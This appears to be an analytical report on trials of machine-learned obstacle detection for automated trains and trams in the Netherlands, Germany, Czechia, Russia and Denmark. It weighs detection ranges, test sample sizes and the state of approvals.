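By December 2026, vehicles with machine-learned obstacle detectors had run automatically on a Dutch main line, a Czech branch line and tram routes in Moscow. The Czech train and the Moscow trams carried passengers, but the law in both countries required a driver or operator on board. The Dutch train carried a safety driver and no passengers. A train in Germany ran without a driver, but this was at a test centre, and its developers had planned to keep machine learning out of its safety functions.

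### A Dutch passenger train on the main line

The best-documented trial took place between June and September 2025 on the 8 km line between Hengelo and Enschede, in the eastern Netherlands. The train operator NS and the manufacturer CAF converted a regional passenger train for GoA4 and ran it empty among ordinary traffic. Braakman and colleagues report 49 automatic runs, totalling 392 km and 9 hours 45 minutes.

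A safety driver rode along to take over if necessary, and a supervisor could stop the run. All the runs took place in daylight, mostly in dry weather with a few spells of light to moderate rain. The team tested only what it calls the "happy flow", in which the track, the signals and the train all work normally. The test permit did not allow changes to the train's existing protection computer, so the team connected the new functions through adapters.

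The first week of moving tests at GoA4 went badly, because several new systems had to work together and it was hard to tell which had caused a problem. The safety driver had to intervene on some approaches to obstacles. A reasonably stable version was ready only at the start of the second and final week. From then on, the train kept to its timetable, stopped in the right places and coupled to other trains, and the safety driver no longer had to intervene for obstacles.

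The detector used a trained network to find objects in stereo camera images. A tracking program then followed each object through successive images and filtered out isolated errors. A second trained network estimated where the train's own track ran, as far as the next switch. As a safety margin, the software treated every object as closer than measured. It also kept an obstacle in memory for some time after it was no longer detected, so that the train would not set off too early.

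The network was designed to recognise four types of object: people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. The team chose these because they appeared in its recordings, and did not include fallen trees or cattle.

The design called for several kinds of sensor, and for hand-written detection software alongside the trained network. The team used only the stereo camera and its network in the moving tests, because they had doubts about the lidar unit's reliability and wanted to concentrate on the operation of the whole train. A hand-written program that grouped lidar returns into objects looked promising, but the team tried it only while the train was standing still. The trial therefore gives no evidence on how well different sensors and detection methods back each other up on a moving train.

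### How far the train could see

The team measured detection ranges with the train standing in a yard at Amersfoort, by day and in good visibility. These are the distances up to which each set of sensors detected an obstacle consistently:

| Obstacle | Stereo camera | Lidar unit, including a long-range camera |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 m | 70 m |
| Another train | 70 m | 90 m |
| Buffer stop | 70 m | 90 m |

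The long-range camera could recognise objects beyond 90 m, but too few laser pulses came back from that distance to locate them.

With full service braking of 1.1 m/s² and a delay of one second, the train can stop within 50 m from 34 km/h. Under the more cautious assumptions used earlier, it can do so from only about 25 km/h. Either speed is sufficient for a yard with a 20 km/h limit.

Detecting a person at 50 m is not enough on the main line, where the train reached at least 80 km/h (Braakman and colleagues also mention 125 km/h, the line's limit). They calculate that the train needs 247 m to stop from 80 km/h, so it would still be doing about 75 km/h when it reached the person. The line has three level crossings. On this stretch, the safety driver, the signals and the crossing barriers kept people safe, and the detector could have contributed very little.

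Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h outside the yards and stations. At that speed the 8 km would take at least 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes in the trial. They also suggest detectors beside the track at level crossings and in curves.

An earlier Dutch trial produced a much larger figure. From 2020 to 2022 the infrastructure manager ProRail, the freight operator Lineas and the manufacturer Alstom automated a freight locomotive and fitted it with cameras and a radar. According to ProRail, a driver was always on board. Railway Gazette's *ATO tests in GoA4* reports that the equipment was effective up to 500 m from an obstacle. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 500 m is a maximum and the later detector's 50 m is the distance within which it detected obstacles consistently. The additional sensors, the radar in particular, may still explain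 part of the difference.

### What ten runs without a miss can prove

The team tested the response to people in the yard at Enschede by driving the train at 20 km/h towards a mannequin on a track. They made at least ten such runs, by day and in dry weather, and the mannequin wore an adult-size reflective vest. In other runs the train approached buffer stops and parked trains and stopped at least 15 m short of them. Braakman and colleagues state that nobody reported a miss during the tests.

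The team trained the network on 8,835 images and validated it on another 600. The network missed obstacles in these 600 still images, and Braakman and colleagues attribute the misses to distance, crowds of people and groups of road vehicles parked some way from the line.

These two results are consistent because the validation scores single images, while each test run covers a whole encounter. At 20 km/h, the system has dozens of images in which it can detect the mannequin, and the tracking program covers short gaps in detection. However, the training and validation images came from the same series of tests with the same train, so even a perfect score would not show how the network performs on another line.

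Braakman and colleagues also ranked the errors by severity, with missing an obstacle that could damage the train as the most severe. They described missing a person as having a high impact without affecting the train's integrity. This order is odd for a railway where nearly all the victims are outside the train.

Ten runs are very few. By the sample-size formula, ten encounters without a miss are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above 26%. Detectors much worse than the 1% target discussed earlier would often pass the same test:

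| True miss rate | Chance of ten runs without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |

Even this calculation is too favourable, because it treats the runs as independent and representative. All of them used a mannequin in the same kind of vest, in one yard and in good weather. The team chose the vest because yard staff wear one. The result is therefore some evidence about detecting staff in a yard in good weather, but hardly any about detecting a trespasser in a dark coat.

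The encounters with buffer stops and parked trains add a little more evidence. If each of the 49 runs had included one such encounter, 49 successes would rule out miss rates above about 6%. But these objects are large, and their presence was expected. The software could even check a buffer stop's position against its map.

The hours on the main line provide almost no evidence about how often the system misses obstacles. If a train meets one dangerous obstacle in 10,000 hours, the chance of meeting one in 9 hours 45 minutes is about one in 1,000.

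People standing near the platform edge often caused false alarms that slowed the train in stations. Braakman and colleagues describe the types of false alarm but do not give a rate for the moving tests, and the trial was too short to show that the rate was low. Even with no false alarms, it could have shown only that they occur less than about once in three hours.

Braakman and colleagues describe the train as incomplete and not ready for use in operation, and leave night running, severe weather and equipment failures to later work. The computer that processed the camera images did develop a fault during the tests, and the train correctly braked and stayed where it was until the system had recovered.

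### AutomatedTrain: driverless at a test centre

The German AutomatedTrain project, which ended in September 2026, ran a train without a driver. DB InfraGO led eight partners, and the government contributed about €42.6 million. The goal was a train that could prepare itself for service, drive from its siding to the first platform and later park itself again.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes two trains with nearly identical hardware but different software. The first, a Siemens Mireo, drove itself at up to 40 km/h at Siemens's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. Its detection system scanned the track ahead, compared what it detected with a digital map and could trigger the horn or the brakes. The second, a Stuttgart S-Bahn train, ran a Bosch detector in shadow mode on the city's suburban network.

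The Bosch detector was tested in real traffic and stations, but it could not affect the train. The Siemens detector controlled the brakes, but at a test centre, where staff largely decide what is on the track. Neither test shows how a detector performs when it controls a train on a line where people can appear without warning.

Press coverage has blurred this difference. Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) describes the project as the first fully automated run in an "open" rail system, one not sealed off from its surroundings. Siemens Mobility's press release, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, also presents driverless running on open railways as feasible. On approval, it says only that the project laid important groundwork.

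According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the independent safety assessor TÜV Süd assessed the requirements and the system architecture, and the project followed the first five of the twelve phases in EN 50126, all of which come before design. A favourable assessment at this stage means that the developers have specified the right requirements, but the later phases have to establish whether the finished detector meets them.

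One successful demonstration is enough to prove that a train can find its way to the platform and brake for an obstacle, but for an approval the developer has to show how rarely the train fails to brake across all the conditions in which it will run. Siemens Mobility's announcement does not give the number of runs, obstacles, misses or false alarms, so outsiders cannot estimate a miss rate from it.

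The Mireo also has a safety platform called AVVO, which controls the brakes and direction of travel and brings the train to a safe state if something malfunctions. It would not help if the detection system missed an obstacle without any malfunction.

Rail authorities can learn little about trained networks from the project, since its partners planned to keep the networks out of safety-relevant functions. If a later version of the Mireo is approved on that basis, a supplier with a trained detector will still have to work out its own way to deal with the missing traceability.

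### RemODtrAIn: a person at the controls again

A follow-up project will use the trained detector again, but in a less demanding role. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) announces RemODtrAIn, which has twelve partners and €17 million in public funding. A person in a control room will drive trains around depots over a 5G mobile network, and AI will detect obstacles "as a support system".

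The partners will drive an ICE 4 high-speed train by remote control at a depot in Cologne and test the radio link with a regional railcar in the Ore Mountains. They plan to test obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn during daily operation. The vehicle tests and validation are due in 2028.

This division of work makes approval easier, because a miss by the detector is dangerous only if the remote driver also overlooks the obstacle. It also lets developers collect evidence before anyone depends on the detector alone. But the detector and the driver are not fully independent, because fog or glare can affect the driver's video too, and a driver who has come to trust the detector may look less carefully.

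RemODtrAIn's partners say they are building on AutomatedTrain and safe.trAIn. Neither project obtained approval for a trained detector, and RemODtrAIn won't finish its tests before 2028. Germany is therefore some years away from relying on a trained detector alone to check the track ahead.

### Czechia: passengers, and a driver who supervises

The Czech signalling company AŽD has carried passengers on an automated train since April 2025. It owns the line, a 24 km rural branch between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov that had closed in 2010. The test car, EDITA, is a converted 1976 railbus. *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (Kampík, 2026) describes its detection equipment as a "system to replace driver's eyes". The system uses neural networks and has two cameras with different focal lengths, an infrared camera and two lidars at each end of the train.

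AŽD says the train had covered more than 3,000 km with passengers by early October 2025, at up to 60 km/h. The company's chief executive says the train stopped only for real obstacles: a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe, and a car that ignored the stop signal at a level crossing.

Taken at face value, this is a good record on false alarms, but it covers a short distance. If there was no unneeded stop in 3,000 km, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 km, again with 95% confidence. A train that runs 100,000 km a year could then make 100 unneeded stops a year. The stop for the hare was also arguably a false alarm, since a human driver would be unlikely to stop for one.

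AŽD's account gives no figures for missed obstacles. It also leaves out how often the driver stepped in and whether anyone searched the recordings for people and animals that the system had overlooked.

The train has a driver because, according to Digital Journal, Czech law still requires someone to supervise it. The passenger service therefore shows that such a train can run with a supervising driver, but it is not a precedent for letting the detector take over the lookout.

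AŽD has also moved part of the obstacle detection off the train. Kampík describes a detector mounted at a level crossing that monitors the whole danger zone and reports an obstacle in less than 0.6 seconds. The signalling system automatically limits approaching trains to 10 km/h before the crossing. From that speed, a train can stop in about 11 m, even with a two-second delay.

Obstacles are easier to detect from a fixed position at a crossing than from a train. A detector at a crossing always views the same small area, so its operating conditions are much narrower and testers can stage as many encounters there as they like. It can also warn a train that is still around a curve. But it protects only that crossing, and trespassers can walk onto the track anywhere.

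AŽD wants daily driverless service on its second line, from Čížkovice to Obrnice, by 2030. Jackson, in *Research*, gives 2029 as the company's target for the first commercial operation. AŽD will first need better evidence and a change in the law. It plans to test the sensors in harsh weather near the Gotthard tunnel and try a lidar with a wider view for curves.

### Moscow: trams under an experimental regime

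Moscow's automated trams have covered by far the most kilometres. One has carried passengers on route 10 since 3 September 2025. By the end of September 2026, the trams had covered more than 56,000 km and carried passengers on more than 150,000 trips, according to the city's deputy mayor, quoted in *В Москве на маршрут вышел пятый беспилотный трамвай* (Мелешенко, 2026). The city then had five automated trams, some used only as test laboratories. A headline of 4 December, *Число беспилотных трамваев в Москве увеличилось до восьми* (Москва 24, 2026), puts the number at eight.

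The trams combine cameras, lidars and radars. Rollingstock World's *Moscow to launch 15 highly automated trams* reports that they detect objects up to 200 m away. Consistent detection at that range would be ample for a tram, since the Siemens tram described earlier needed about 80 m to stop from 50 km/h.

Moscow's autonomous tram has a driver in the cab, although the authorities class it as grade 3, which usually means a vehicle without one. According to the Tribune's *Moscow launches Russia's first AI-powered autonomous tram for passengers*, federal law requires an operator, who supervises the system and handles tasks such as fare control. The service runs under what Rollingstock World's *PC TS tram with high grade of automation launched in Moscow* calls an "experimental legal regime".

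This comes closest to an approval of a trained detector in public service. It covers particular trams in one city, with an operator on board. The published evidence from before the launch is more than 8,000 km of testing without an accident, first at night without passengers and later with passengers.

Statistically, 8,000 km without an accident is compatible with one accident every 2,700 km. More importantly, the record reflects the combined performance of the tram and its operator. If the operator braked for a pedestrian whom the system had missed, the run still counts as accident-free. To judge the detector alone, an assessor would need a list of every intervention and an analysis of what would have happened without it.

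It is unclear whether Moscow has already run a fully driverless tram. Москва 24's *Тестирование полностью беспилотных трамваев начнется в России в 2027 году* (2026) says tests of fully driverless trams will begin in Russia in 2027. However, Говорит Москва's *В Москве запустили пятый беспилотный трамвай* links to a November 2025 headline saying that the city's first "fully driverless" tram had launched. The phrase may mean different things in the two reports, or one tram may have run briefly with an empty cab.

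Near Yekaterinburg, another Russian operator has run a tram around its depot without human input. According to Rollingstock World's *Verkhnepyshminskiy Tram takes a step towards driverless operations*, the tram stops 7 to 10 m before an obstruction and continues when the track is clear. The operator hopes to start passenger service by 2028, but first needs the government to approve an experimental regime like Moscow's.

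None of the Dutch, German, Czech or Russian accounts describes an approval for a trained detector to watch for obstacles in place of a driver on passenger trains with no staff on board. An approval may exist in another country or for another kind of railway, such as an isolated freight line, where the safety case would be easier to make.

### How existing driverless lines deal with obstacles

Most driverless passenger lines already in service are closed off, like the metros mentioned at the start. Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026) gives American examples. Honolulu's driverless line is elevated, as are the older ones in Detroit and Miami, and the automated line that Los Angeles is planning would run underground.

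Closed lines still have stations, where passengers stand next to the track and may fall onto it. Operators can install platform doors that open only when a train is there, or sensors that monitor the track along the platform and stop approaching trains. Manufacturers treat platform detection and on-train detection as separate products. Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways*, for example, describes one system for platforms and another for trains. Like the Czech crossing detector, a platform system always monitors the same place.

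An accident can delay automation for years, even on a closed line. In 2009, a collision on Washington's metro killed nine people after a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart. The metro switched off its automatic driving, which still had an operator in the cab, and did not restore it on the Red Line until 2024. Its chief executive says the fault had nothing to do with the automatic driving. Officials have only recently advanced a plan for fully automatic trains there.

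Copenhagen will be a larger test. The Danish operator DSB has ordered 226 driverless trains for the S-Bane, the city's suburban network, from Siemens Mobility and Stadler for about €3 billion. Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) calls the S-Bane the largest open rail system planned for GoA4. Automated running is due to begin in 2030, the first of the new trains should enter service in 2032, and the whole network is to be driverless by 2033.

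The published details of the contract cover the radio-based signalling that will control the trains and keep them apart, but not how the trains will deal with people or objects on the track. DSB could rely on fences and platform sensors, on detectors on the trains, or on both.

Under the planned timetable, trains in the central section will run every 90 seconds, so one that stops for five minutes because of a shadow will hold up at least three others behind it. The delays from such false alarms are a strong reason to prefer fences and fixed sensors wherever they are practical. If DSB can protect the whole network this way, Copenhagen may become fully driverless without anyone having to approve a trained detector on a train.
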